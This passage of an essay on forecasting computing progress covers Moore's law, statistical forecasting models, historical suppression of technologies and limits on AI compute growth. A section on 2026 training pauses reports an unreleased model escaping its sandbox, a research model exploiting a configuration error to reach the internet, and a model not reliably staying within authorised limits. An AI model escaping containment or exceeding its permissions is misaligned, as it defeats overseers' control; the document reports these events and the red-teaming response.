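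Lo's second reason was that the number of impurity atoms in a transistor was falling exponentially and would reach about one by 2020. He wrote that simple extrapolation would make no sense after that. Engineers avoided this problem by reshaping the transistor so that the channel, the part that switches on and off, needs almost no impurities. Density did grow more slowly from about 2020, so Lo was roughly right about the date, but his reasons were mostly wrong.

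Moore came closer in September 2007, when he expected the law to last another 10 to 15 years. A reader of Slashdot (2007), a technology news site, replied that the industry always finds a new process when the old one reaches its limits, because the new one makes money. The reader expected X-ray lithography to be one of the next processes, but chipmakers never adopted it.

People also disagree about what counts as an end. When Intel fell behind schedule in the 2010s, its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, cited Moore's 1975 revision of his law as a precedent, according to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*. If every slowdown counts as a revision, no prediction of an end can come true. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* points out that the number of transistors per chip has kept to the trend, but the law looks stagnant by Moore's original standard, which included cost. Someone who predicted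 that transistors would stop getting cheaper may therefore have been right.

In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law*, the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson puts his own record on the law at 38 to 0. His record would look much the same shortly before the law really ended. Suppose a trend lasts exactly fifty years, and every year somebody predicts that it will end within ten. The first forty predictions are wrong and the last ten are right. A year before the end, only the wrong ones have expired, so someone who disagreed with every prediction would have a score of 40 to 0. A long run of false alarms therefore shows that people raise alarms too easily, but not that the trend isn't about to end.

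### Predicted continuations

Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz, and the industry's 2001 roadmap planned for speeds above that around 2010. The first Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 gigahertz, so reaching 10 would have taken fewer than three doublings. But heat ended the rapid growth in clock speeds within a few years, and Intel cancelled the planned successor to the Pentium 4 in 2004. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop processor was still well below 10 gigahertz.

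Kryder's projection for disk drives, Edholm's law for wired networks and the telephone companies' expectations of internet traffic also proved far too optimistic. Moore's 1965 forecast was much more accurate, perhaps partly because it covered only ten years and he had checked that known manufacturing methods could achieve it.

Past success can also make people overconfident. A 2005 article from the Electrochemical Society claimed that new technology had always overcome the barriers to Moore's law. That was true of density, but clock speeds were levelling off at the time. Pat Gelsinger, who became Intel's chief executive in 2021, called the law "alive and well" and said that Intel could beat it. According to Future Timeline, he later discussed a pace slower than doubling every two years.

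Some forecasters try to build the slowdown into the trend. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, notes that the doubling time of density has gone from one year to two to more than three, and replaces the exponential with

log(density) = a · x / ln(x) + b

where x is the number of years since 1943 and a and b are constants. Zhang bets that this curve will hold for another 20 years. But it bends too little to match the slowdown it is meant to describe. If the doubling time was two years in 1975, the formula gives 2.3 years in 2022 and 2.4 in 2042. Imec's roadmap implies about seven years for the period to 2038, so the bet looks likely to fail.

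### A forecaster who graded himself

*The pace of progress, 4 years later* is a rare case of a forecaster checking their own work. In late 2021 its author argued on the forum LessWrong that transistors were still shrinking on trend, that supposed physical limits left much more room than people claimed, and that AI developers had the money to build far larger systems even if shrinking stopped.

The forecast about money was clearly right, but the one about shrinking did worse. By the time of the review, the densest chips, from TSMC's 3 nm generation, were only about 35% denser than Apple's M1 of 2020, largely because on-chip memory cells had stopped shrinking. The author concedes he should have seen how serious this problem was. The industry's roadmap had also postponed one target for finer wires from 2028 to 2033. The author could not tell whether chipmakers had reached a plateau or had found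 easier ways to improve their chips.

His forecast for DRAM was too pessimistic, because DRAM kept improving at about a doubling per decade. Meanwhile, little more had been heard about most of the new kinds of memory that might have replaced it. He concluded that he had "overestimated how much help it is to have ten prospective solutions to one problem".

The chance of a technology jump depends on each candidate's chance of success as well as on the number of candidates. If ten technologies each have an independent 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 40%. If each has a 1% chance, the probability is under 10%. The chances are not really independent, because every candidate has to beat the same established product.

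The review also returns to another forum member's reply to the original post, which gave a 65% chance that operations per joule on standard AI chips would rise about tenfold by 2028, and a 10% chance that they would rise a hundredfold. The author, who had been more pessimistic, asked the AI model Claude for an estimate. Claude estimated that the improvement so far was about 2.9-fold and projected roughly 8-fold by 2028. Steady improvement of 2.9-fold every four years would give only about 6.4-fold over seven years, so the tenfold gain looks doubtful. The verdict on the prediction may depend on whether people count the switch to shorter numbers as an improvement.

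This prediction is easier to grade than most of the author's own because it has a number and a date. He had to leave several of those undecided, including one about stacking circuits in three dimensions. A forecaster who grades his own predictions can also choose which ones to grade and how strictly.

### Testing rules on many technologies

A fairer test applies the same rule to many technologies and counts every result. For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used a method called hindcasting. For each past year, they fitted a rule to the earlier data and compared its forecasts with what happened later.

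They tested six rules. In a generalised Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. Wright's law links cost to cumulative production, and they also tried it with a one-year delay. A rule by the engineer Goddard uses yearly production instead, on the theory that costs fall because of economies of scale. The last two combined Wright's law with either Moore's or Goddard's.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. Goddard's rule did worse over short periods, and Moore's law did slightly worse over long ones. The combination of Wright's and Moore's laws matched past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. The choice of technology affected the size of the errors about ten times as much as the choice of rule. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found that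 Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's. Their errors were usually similar in size and direction.

This does not settle whether progress depends on time or on production. Production of almost every technology in the database grew roughly exponentially, so the two laws gave nearly the same forecasts, as Sahal's result implies. The database had too few cases in which production stopped growing exponentially to test whether progress lasts only while somebody pays for it.

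### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. In their basic model, a random walk with drift, it changes each year by

y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + n(t)

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, which is negative if the cost is falling. The shock, n(t), is random, with mean zero and standard deviation K. An ordinary trend line assumes costs return to the line after an unusual year. In a random walk, an unusual year changes the starting point for every year after it, so errors accumulate.

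To forecast the cost τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and add μ · τ. If they estimate the drift from the last m yearly changes, the variance of the error is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from errors in the estimated drift, which push the forecast further off every year.

They tested the model with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but their squares were about twice as large. The reason seems to be that good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year, which changes the variance to

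K² / (1 + θ²) · [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m) · (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

With θ = 0.63, this matched the errors well.

DRAM makes a good example. Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.45, or a price fall of 36% a year, and a K of 0.38. They had 37 years of prices, so m is 36. For a forecast ten years ahead, the calculation is:

central forecast = e^(−0.45 × 10) = 0.011, or 1.1% of the starting price

τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100/36 = 12.8

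standard deviation = 0.38 × √(32.2/1.40) = 1.83

Here 32.2 is the value of the square bracket and 1.40 is 1 + θ². About 95% of outcomes should lie within two standard deviations, or within a factor of e^3.65 (about 38) of the central forecast. The table gives results for four horizons, with a starting price of 100.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 30 to 138 |
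| 5 | 11 | 1 to 114 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.03 to 43 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.00004 to 3.9 |

After 2010, DRAM prices fell by only 12% to 15% a year. Ten years at those rates would leave prices at 20% to 28% of their starting level, about twenty times the central forecast but still inside the range. Without the correction for runs of good and bad years, the top of the range would have been 17%, too low to include this outcome. The corrected formula allowed for the end of a decades-long trend, but only by giving a range whose top was almost 1,500 times its bottom, which is too wide for planning a factory or a data centre.

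Computing is harder to forecast than most technologies because it improves so quickly. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster usually have larger yearly shocks, with a typical shock roughly three-quarters the size of the average yearly improvement. Their forecasts more than about eleven years ahead also tended to be slightly too optimistic, though they had much less data at that range.

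Other tests give mixed results. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to processor data from 1970 to 2014. All the transistor counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within the forecast range, but four years is a short test. In another, every method underestimated how quickly the costs of six energy technologies would fall.

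### What these tests miss

Farmer and Lafond chose technologies mainly by whether data were available, and people are more likely to keep long records of products that succeed. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose full records showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which technologies to leave out. The error ranges are therefore probably too narrow for a new technology that may never improve, such as a possible successor to silicon.

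The model also cannot predict a break in a trend. Past breaks widen the error range, but the central forecast always continues the old trend. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of shocks too large for a normal distribution, yet the memory shortage produced one. The contract price of a common DRAM chip rose about 5.5-fold between October 2025 and September 2026. Even allowing for the slower trend since 2010, that is almost five standard deviations above the one-year forecast, which should happen about once in a million years. The comparison is rough because it uses the price of one chip instead of a yearly average, but that does not easily explain so large a gap.

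Knowledge of the technology can help where the formula cannot. An engineer who knew in 2010 how hard it was becoming to shrink DRAM's capacitors had good reason to expect slower progress than the old trend implied. But the engineers who wrongly warned in the mid-1970s that progress would end also knew their technology well.

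## When progress was held back on purpose

Governments and companies have several times delayed devices that millions of people wanted to buy, so economic importance alone does not prevent deliberate delay. The results have varied widely. In a delay, the device arrives later than it could have. In local suppression, one company or country blocks it while others carry on. In a lasting worldwide halt, nobody builds it anywhere for decades. A long delay is enough to refute the claim that progress keeps to a schedule, but only a lasting worldwide halt would refute the claim that progress cannot be stopped.

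### The mobile telephone

Engineers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, proposed the cellular telephone in 1947. They wanted to divide a city into small cells, each with its own weak transmitter, so that callers in different parts of the city could use the same radio frequency at once. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, licensed the service in 1982, and the first network opened in Chicago late in 1983.

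The FCC deserves blame for only part of the thirty-five-year wait. A cellular network has to follow each phone and move it to a new frequency when it enters another cell, which takes electronics that nobody had in 1947. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, judges that the technology was ready by the early 1970s and that the FCC's indecision delayed cellular service by seven to ten years. The FCC may also share the blame for some of the earlier wait, because it didn't begin its inquiry into finding more frequencies for mobile phones until 1968.

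The dispute was about who should run the networks. AT&T wanted a single provider in each city, arguing that one network would make better use of scarce frequencies. Its potential competitors wanted the FCC to exclude AT&T, because mobile phones might one day compete with its landlines. The FCC made other decisions before settling on two providers per city in the early 1980s. By then people in Japan and Scandinavia could already buy the service, which ran on equipment invented at Bell Laboratories. Hausman thinks the FCC might have taken even longer without that pressure from abroad.

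To estimate what the delay cost, Hausman calculated the consumer surplus, the difference between what people would have been willing to pay and what they actually paid. He collected prices and subscriber numbers from the thirty largest American metropolitan areas for 1989 to 1993. After allowing for income, population, commuting time and state regulation, he found that a 1% higher price reduced the number of subscribers by about 0.51%. His more cautious calculation treats demand as a straight line:

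yearly surplus = ½ · (P/ε) · Q · 12

Here P is the average monthly bill of $48.84, ε is the price elasticity of 0.51 and Q is the 42 million subscribers of 1996. P/ε is how far the bill would have to rise before nobody subscribed. The result is about $24 billion a year. With a curved demand line he got $49.8 billion, with a standard error of $22.6 billion, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $5 billion to $94 billion.

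Hausman thought the $24 billion estimate was too low. He put the price at which demand would vanish at $97 a month, although some customers were already being charged up to $125. But $97 seems to be how much the monthly bill would have to rise for demand to vanish, which would bring the price to about $145. The $24 billion estimate is therefore more reasonable than he suggests.

He then estimated how much consumers would have gained in 1983 if the service had already existed for ten years. Assuming it would have been as popular as in 1994 but 50% more expensive, he found that they lost $33.5 billion that year, in 1994 dollars. With half as much demand, the loss was $16.7 billion. He put the cost of the whole delay at close to $100 billion, and an earlier study had put it at $85 billion. These figures are probably too high, because a network opened in 1973 would have served mostly car phones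 for years. By Moore's law, a chip in 1983 had about one forty-fifth as many transistors as one in 1994, and Motorola's first handheld phone cost $3,995.

The FCC also held up voice mail. AT&T applied to offer it in 1981, but the FCC refused to let the company combine it with ordinary telephone service, fearing that AT&T would subsidise the service from its local monopoly. The court order that broke up AT&T then barred the new regional companies from offering it. They received permission in 1988 and started in 1990, five to seven years late by Hausman's estimate. He valued the service at about $1.3 billion a year, far less than mobile phones, and people could buy answering machines in the meantime. Hausman later testified for local telephone companies in a dispute over FCC rules, so he was not a neutral observer, but his basic point that a ban deprives all buyers while a high price deters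 only some is sound.

### Magnetic recording

Half a century earlier, AT&T itself had kept recorded messages off its network. By 1934 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, had built an answering machine that used magnetic tape. According to Gizmodo, AT&T ordered the laboratory to stop all research into magnetic storage and concealed Hickman's work. The historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the company's archives and published the story in 1993. He concluded that AT&T "refused to develop magnetic recording for consumer use" and discouraged others from doing so.

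AT&T's reason, according to company memoranda described in Communications of the ACM, was that it believed magnetic tape and the telephone were incompatible. Its managers worried that people would stop discussing business or private matters by telephone if the person at the other end could record them.

Hickman's work stayed hidden for about sixty years, but AT&T kept tape off the market for a much shorter time. German companies developed tape recorders during the 1930s, American engineers brought some home after the war, and the California company Ampex was selling its own by 1948. Answering machines with magnetic recording didn't arrive until 1953, because AT&T could still object to what customers connected to its lines. Counting from 1934, AT&T held back tape recorders for about fourteen years and answering machines for about nineteen. The block ended because AT&T had no power over German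 engineers, and the basic idea of magnetic recording had been public since a Danish inventor demonstrated it around 1900.

### FM radio

Frequency modulation (FM) carries sound by varying the frequency of a radio wave instead of its strength, which removes most static. Edwin Armstrong patented the modern form in 1933 and predicted in 1940 that it would replace the older AM system within five years. FM's share of American listeners did not overtake AM's until after 1979 (Slotten 1996, *Rainbow in the Sky*).

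In the traditional account, the radio company RCA and its network NBC suppressed FM to protect their AM business, with help from the FCC. The main evidence is the FCC's decision on 27 June 1945 to move FM from 42–50 megahertz to the higher frequencies it still uses. The move made existing transmitters and receivers obsolete. To ease the change, the FCC let stations use both bands, which they did until January 1949, according to We Are Broadcasters.

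The official reason was interference. Kenneth Norton, an engineer, had predicted that distant signals would bounce off the upper atmosphere and disrupt the lower band when sunspot activity next peaked. He based part of his case on the mistaken assumption that signals from South America could reach the United States in one bounce above the equator. Armstrong pointed out that a single bounce covers at most 2,200 miles, and the equator is about 3,000 miles from the big eastern cities. Norton admitted the mistake well before the FCC decided, but stood by his prediction.

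Slotten found that the conspiracy theory fits the records poorly. RCA and NBC opposed the move, and he saw no evidence that their executives secretly wanted it. FM also received at least ninety channels, more than the seventy-five its supporters had requested. But most of the companies that supported the move had not yet invested much in FM, and the move let them start on equal terms with those that had.

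Armstrong himself thought the change had set FM back by a little more than two years, so it cannot explain most of the four decades FM took to overtake AM. Television drew away money and audiences in the 1950s, and FM recovered after stereo broadcasting began in 1961 and the FCC stopped many owners from repeating their AM programmes on FM. The FCC had never banned FM, so there was no ban to lift. Manufacturers and stations had to rebuild, and then offer listeners something they could not already get.

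### Advanced chips for China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of powerful AI accelerators and the equipment for making advanced chips. The first rules covered accelerators that were both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 whose connections ran at only 400 gigabytes per second, and sold it in China until the government tightened the rules in October 2023. The next version, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's speed at 16-bit arithmetic but faster memory, which made it poor for training models but good for running them.

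The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024. To cope with the chips' slower connections, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. The restrictions thus made training less efficient but did not keep DeepSeek from building a strong model. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, because Chinese developers started behind, could learn from published research and could rent computers abroad.

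The effect on manufacturing is clearer. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, has not been able to ship them to China since 2019 because it lacks an export licence. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, produced 7 nm chips with older machines by 2022, about four years after TSMC. Making more advanced chips on those machines requires printing each layer in more steps, which raises costs and the number of faulty chips. But the controls also gave Chinese buyers a strong reason to order from domestic suppliers such as Huawei, whose sales help pay for better Chinese chips.

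The controls have also changed over time. The United States allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025, and in December President Trump said he would allow exports of the faster H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20. This suppression was local and did not slow progress in chips elsewhere. If price-performance keeps growing by 49% a year, a buyer limited to one year's chips will, five years later, get about a seventh as much computing for the same money as other buyers.

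### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 two leading AI companies held back some of their own work. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that the company was moving resources to safety.

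A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, and repaired the previously unknown flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year and had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

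OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic's pause was still in force at the beginning of December. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company has put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up part of the lost time.

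These are short interruptions. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, which amounts to 5% in 11 days and 20% in six weeks. Even so, OpenAI said its September pause did real harm to its competitive position, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

The companies may have had reasons besides safety. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese version of the same article, cites the journalist Reed Albergotti, who argues that a slowdown suits AI companies because each new model costs much more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced the delay. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed that the industry should slow down, but his company would sell fewer chips if it did.

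A longer pause would probably need a law. If competitors agree to slow down, courts may treat them as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Amodei wants legislation that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. OpenAI proposes a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve, but it has not explained what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

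### Whether rivals simply take over

The usual objection to slowing down is that someone less careful will go ahead, as Vinge argued in 1993. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace replies that people give up valuable technologies more often than this objection implies. Her examples include nuclear energy, geoengineering and genetic changes to human embryos. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Technologies also stall when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

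These examples show that economic pressure is weaker than people often assume. They are less useful for judging a race, because few of the technologies on Grace's list seemed likely to give a decisive advantage to whoever developed them first. She therefore also examines the race itself, using a simple game.

Two players each have ten units of wealth and can either build a powerful AI or hold back. Building costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's ten, unless the AI causes a disaster, in which case both lose everything. Grace works out the case where the chance of disaster is 50%. For any chance p, if the rival holds back, building brings

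9 · (1 − p) − 11 · p = 9 − 20p

and holding back brings 0. If the rival builds, building brings −1 − 10p and holding back brings −10. The best choice therefore depends on p:

| Chance of disaster | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

When the risk is in the middle range, each player should do whatever the other does, so two players who trust each other can both stop. But Grace reports that the median AI researcher puts the chance of human extinction at 5% to 10%, where building is the better choice in the game. She points out that the game's numbers are invented and that extinction is far worse than losing ten units. If a disaster means losing D units instead, building against a rival who holds back has an expected payoff of 9 − (10 + D) · p, where p is the risk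 of disaster. At a 5% risk, holding back is better whenever D is above 170, which is seventeen times the prize.

If the rival is certain to build, a worse disaster does not strengthen the case for holding back. Both choices then carry the same expected loss from disaster, D · p, so building remains better unless p is above 90%. The game assumes that a second builder adds no risk and that a careful player cannot make the other one safer. Grace drops the second assumption in a more detailed model, where half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In one of her examples, the best policy is to put everything into safety, even though unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival is racing at full speed.

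The disagreement is about whether restraint changes what rivals do. Grace thinks it can, because countries often adopt similar rules without a treaty, and a government that understood the danger would have its own reasons to stop. There is little support for her view in the history of communications. While American regulators hesitated over mobile phones and AT&T suppressed magnetic tape recording, companies abroad went ahead with both technologies, and their success helped end the restraint in each case.

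### How a worldwide halt could happen

None of these cases from communications and computing was a lasting worldwide halt. Human cloning comes closest among Grace's examples. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but thirty years later there is no confirmed human clone, even though no treaty binds every country. However, cloning has few customers, and most people find the idea repugnant. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons but secretly ran a huge programme for years afterwards, which shows the danger of relying on treaties alone.

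Governments have also ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons, gases that millions of people used in refrigerators and spray cans. Countries phased them out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 because they were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers could switch to other gases, so people could still have refrigerators. If governments banned better chips or more capable AI, buyers would have no such replacement.

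But advanced chips are easier to stop than magnetic tape was. Any competent electronics company could build a tape recorder, whereas only three companies make leading-edge chips, and all of them depend on ASML's machines. Vinge's argument that someone else will go ahead holds only if someone else is able to. A few governments acting together could therefore hold back chips everywhere for years, though so far they have used this power only to keep particular countries behind.

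## What the hardware record implies for AI

Anyone who expects AI to keep improving because chips keep improving is assuming that better chips account for much of the growth in training compute, and that training compute accounts for much of the growth in what AI systems can do. Both links exist, but they are weaker than charts of exponential growth suggest. Cheaper computation supplies only about a quarter of the growth in training compute and, by a rough calculation, around a tenth of the growth in capability.

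### Where the extra computation came from

A developer can get more computation from faster chips, more chips or longer training runs. Epoch AI estimated how much each contributed for the largest models released since 2018:

| Source | Growth per year | Share of the total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | about 27% |

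The three rates multiply to give growth of 3.6-fold a year, so each rate's share of that growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of the three logarithms. Epoch AI's direct estimate is 4.2-fold. The two figures differ because some models lack data on chips and others lack data on running time.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold). The recent growth rate is uncertain because developers now publish little about their training runs.

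Price-performance determines how much compute a fixed budget buys. At 49% a year, its improvement accounts for ln(1.49)/ln(5), or 25%, of fivefold annual growth in compute. Most of the rest comes from higher spending, which pays for more chips and for longer use of them.

Longer runs will soon stop helping. A developer who waits can start with better chips and better algorithms, so a late start can overtake an early one. Suppose that hardware and algorithms together improve at a rate g. A run that lasts d years and must end on a fixed date then achieves an amount of useful work proportional to

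d · e^(−g·d)

The second factor accounts for the older technology that a developer must use if it starts earlier. The product is largest when d = 1/g. If chips improve 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, g is ln(1.35) + ln(3), or 1.40, and the best run lasts 8.6 months. This matches the limit Epoch AI calculated. Frontier runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and should reach the limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. The people who expect ceilings are right about run length, although faster progress lowers this ceiling. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, for example, the best run would last less than six months.

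The larger risk is that spending stops growing. Chip research would then probably slow down too, because chip sales pay for it. Bloom and colleagues' figures show how quickly transistor density becomes harder to improve. If price-performance behaves similarly and the number of researchers stays constant, it grows by a factor of

(1 + β · r · t)^(1/β)

after t years, where r is today's growth rate of ln(1.49), or 0.40, and β is 0.19. The table compares the time that a tenfold increase in training compute would take in each case.

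| What happens | Growth per year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Current trend continues | 5-fold | 1.4 years |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6-fold | 1.8 years |
| Spending stops growing | 1.49-fold | 5.8 years |
| Spending and chip research both stop growing | 1.49-fold at first, then slower | 7.2 years |

These figures strongly support the view that progress lasts only while somebody funds it. In the last two rows, chips would still improve, but AI developers would wait four or five times as long for the same increase.

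### What limits spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mainly in data centres. Tom's Hardware calculated that this was 77% more than the year before. Epoch AI puts total AI investment at close to $1 trillion a year. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors.

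*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites data showing that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Training costs have risen faster, at 3.5-fold a year. If both rates continued, the cost of training relative to revenue would double every four and a half years. Outside investors currently cover most of the companies' spending, so budgets depend on what investors expect AI to earn later. Customers' experience so far is mixed. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that the paper also cites, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years, though on average they expected a 1.4% gain in productivity over the next three.

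Total spending on chips has grown far more slowly than the cost of the largest training runs. Epoch AI's figures for each type of accelerator add up to about $39 billion in the last quarter of 2024 and $60 billion a year later, an increase of 56%. The total computing power of accelerators sold in a quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

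The leading developers have grown faster than the total by taking a larger share of it. Once they use most of the world's accelerators, their growth will depend on how fast chipmakers and builders expand. Keeping up the old pace would then require total investment to grow faster, from a base of nearly $1 trillion. If it grew 3.5-fold a year, it would exceed a world economy of $100 trillion in less than four years.

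Electricity sets another limit. If training compute grows fivefold a year while runs get 1.4 times longer and chips 1.4 times more energy-efficient each year, the power needed for the largest run grows about 2.6-fold a year. A developer who uses one gigawatt today would need 6.5 gigawatts in two years. Epoch AI estimates that AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's electricity use.

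Builders have so far been quicker than expected. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data centre to take four to five years to build and to open in late 2029 or 2030. By November 2026, it expected Hyperion to have more than twice the capacity of today's largest site by January 2028, and estimated that a gigawatt site usually takes about two years to build. Local opposition may become a bigger obstacle than construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that it stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Memory is also scarce, and its higher price means that a given budget buys fewer complete systems.

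The fibre boom of the late 1990s is only partly comparable to current spending on AI. Telephone companies built for traffic that didn't exist, whereas AI companies are short of chips and memory. Investors could still lose heavily if revenue grows more slowly than they expect, even if every data centre is busy when it opens. A crash would also leave behind less durable equipment, because an accelerator falls far behind newer ones within a few years, while owners of unused fibre could improve it for decades by changing the equipment at its ends. Bandwidth prices kept falling after the telecoms crash even though carriers halved their investment, so a crash in AI spending need not end progress in AI, but it would remove the largest source of growth in training compute.

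### The argument for a slowdown after 2028

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worked out when the money might run out. He compared the largest training systems two years apart and extended the trend:

| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | 7 × 10¹⁸ | not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
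| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | On trend | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | On trend | not given | $770 billion |

Nesov considered the 2028 system barely plausible and thought the 2030 system would be out of reach unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. A single system would cost more than the four largest investors planned to spend on everything in 2026. The computing power of the largest system would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. If spending then stopped growing and price-performance rose 1.4-fold a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

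Readers of the post disputed the second half of the calculation. One pointed out that a slump would force Nvidia to cut its profit margin. Nesov replied that this could lower the cost of a system by at most about 60%, which would shorten the 22-year wait by less than three years. Another reader estimated growth from the supply side, with chip production rising 1.3-fold a year and chips improving 1.2-fold. Together these give growth of 1.56-fold a year, which shortens the wait to 17 years. Epoch AI's newer figure for price-performance gives 19 years. But if chip research also stopped growing, the formula used above gives about 43 years. The date of 2050 is therefore very uncertain, but the pace stays far below the current one under all of these assumptions.

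Current building plans are consistent with a slowdown, and perhaps an earlier one. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, somewhat more than Nesov expected for 2026. His trend requires about 15 million in 2028, but Hyperion should have 3.7 million at the start of that year. Training compute may still keep up with the trend, because developers can train one model across several sites, but they would have to link sites on a very large scale.

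Nesov also expected developers to run short of text. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) for each token, a word or piece of a word. This saves computation but increases the amount of data that training can usefully absorb. Training compute is roughly 6 · N · D, where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. For a design that activates one part in 32, Nesov estimated that the best ratio might be 240 tokens per parameter. With N = D/240, the data requirement is

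D = √(40 · training compute)

A training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations would need 400 trillion tokens, and one of 5 × 10²⁸ would need 1,400 trillion. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion, including low-quality text. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss and up to fifteen times with some benefit, so the supply of text is a gradual constraint. Synthetic text and video might ease it further.

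His remaining worry was about reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers. In one experiment, this training made models more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt. But when researchers allowed enough attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the test, the original models solved more problems than the trained ones. The training might make existing abilities more reliable without creating new ones. Benchmark scores kept rising quickly through 2026, which weakens this concern, although the benchmarks contain a lot of mathematics and reasoning, where this kind of training works best.

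The philosopher Toby Ord also expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He emphasises that many recent gains came from letting models do more computation for each answer, which costs money every time somebody uses them. Critics reply that developers can train the next model on the best of these long answers, so that the improvement lasts without the recurring cost. Others point out that the next hundredfold increase in pre-training needs data centres that will open between 2028 and 2030, so slow progress before then would be weak evidence about whether larger models still work better.

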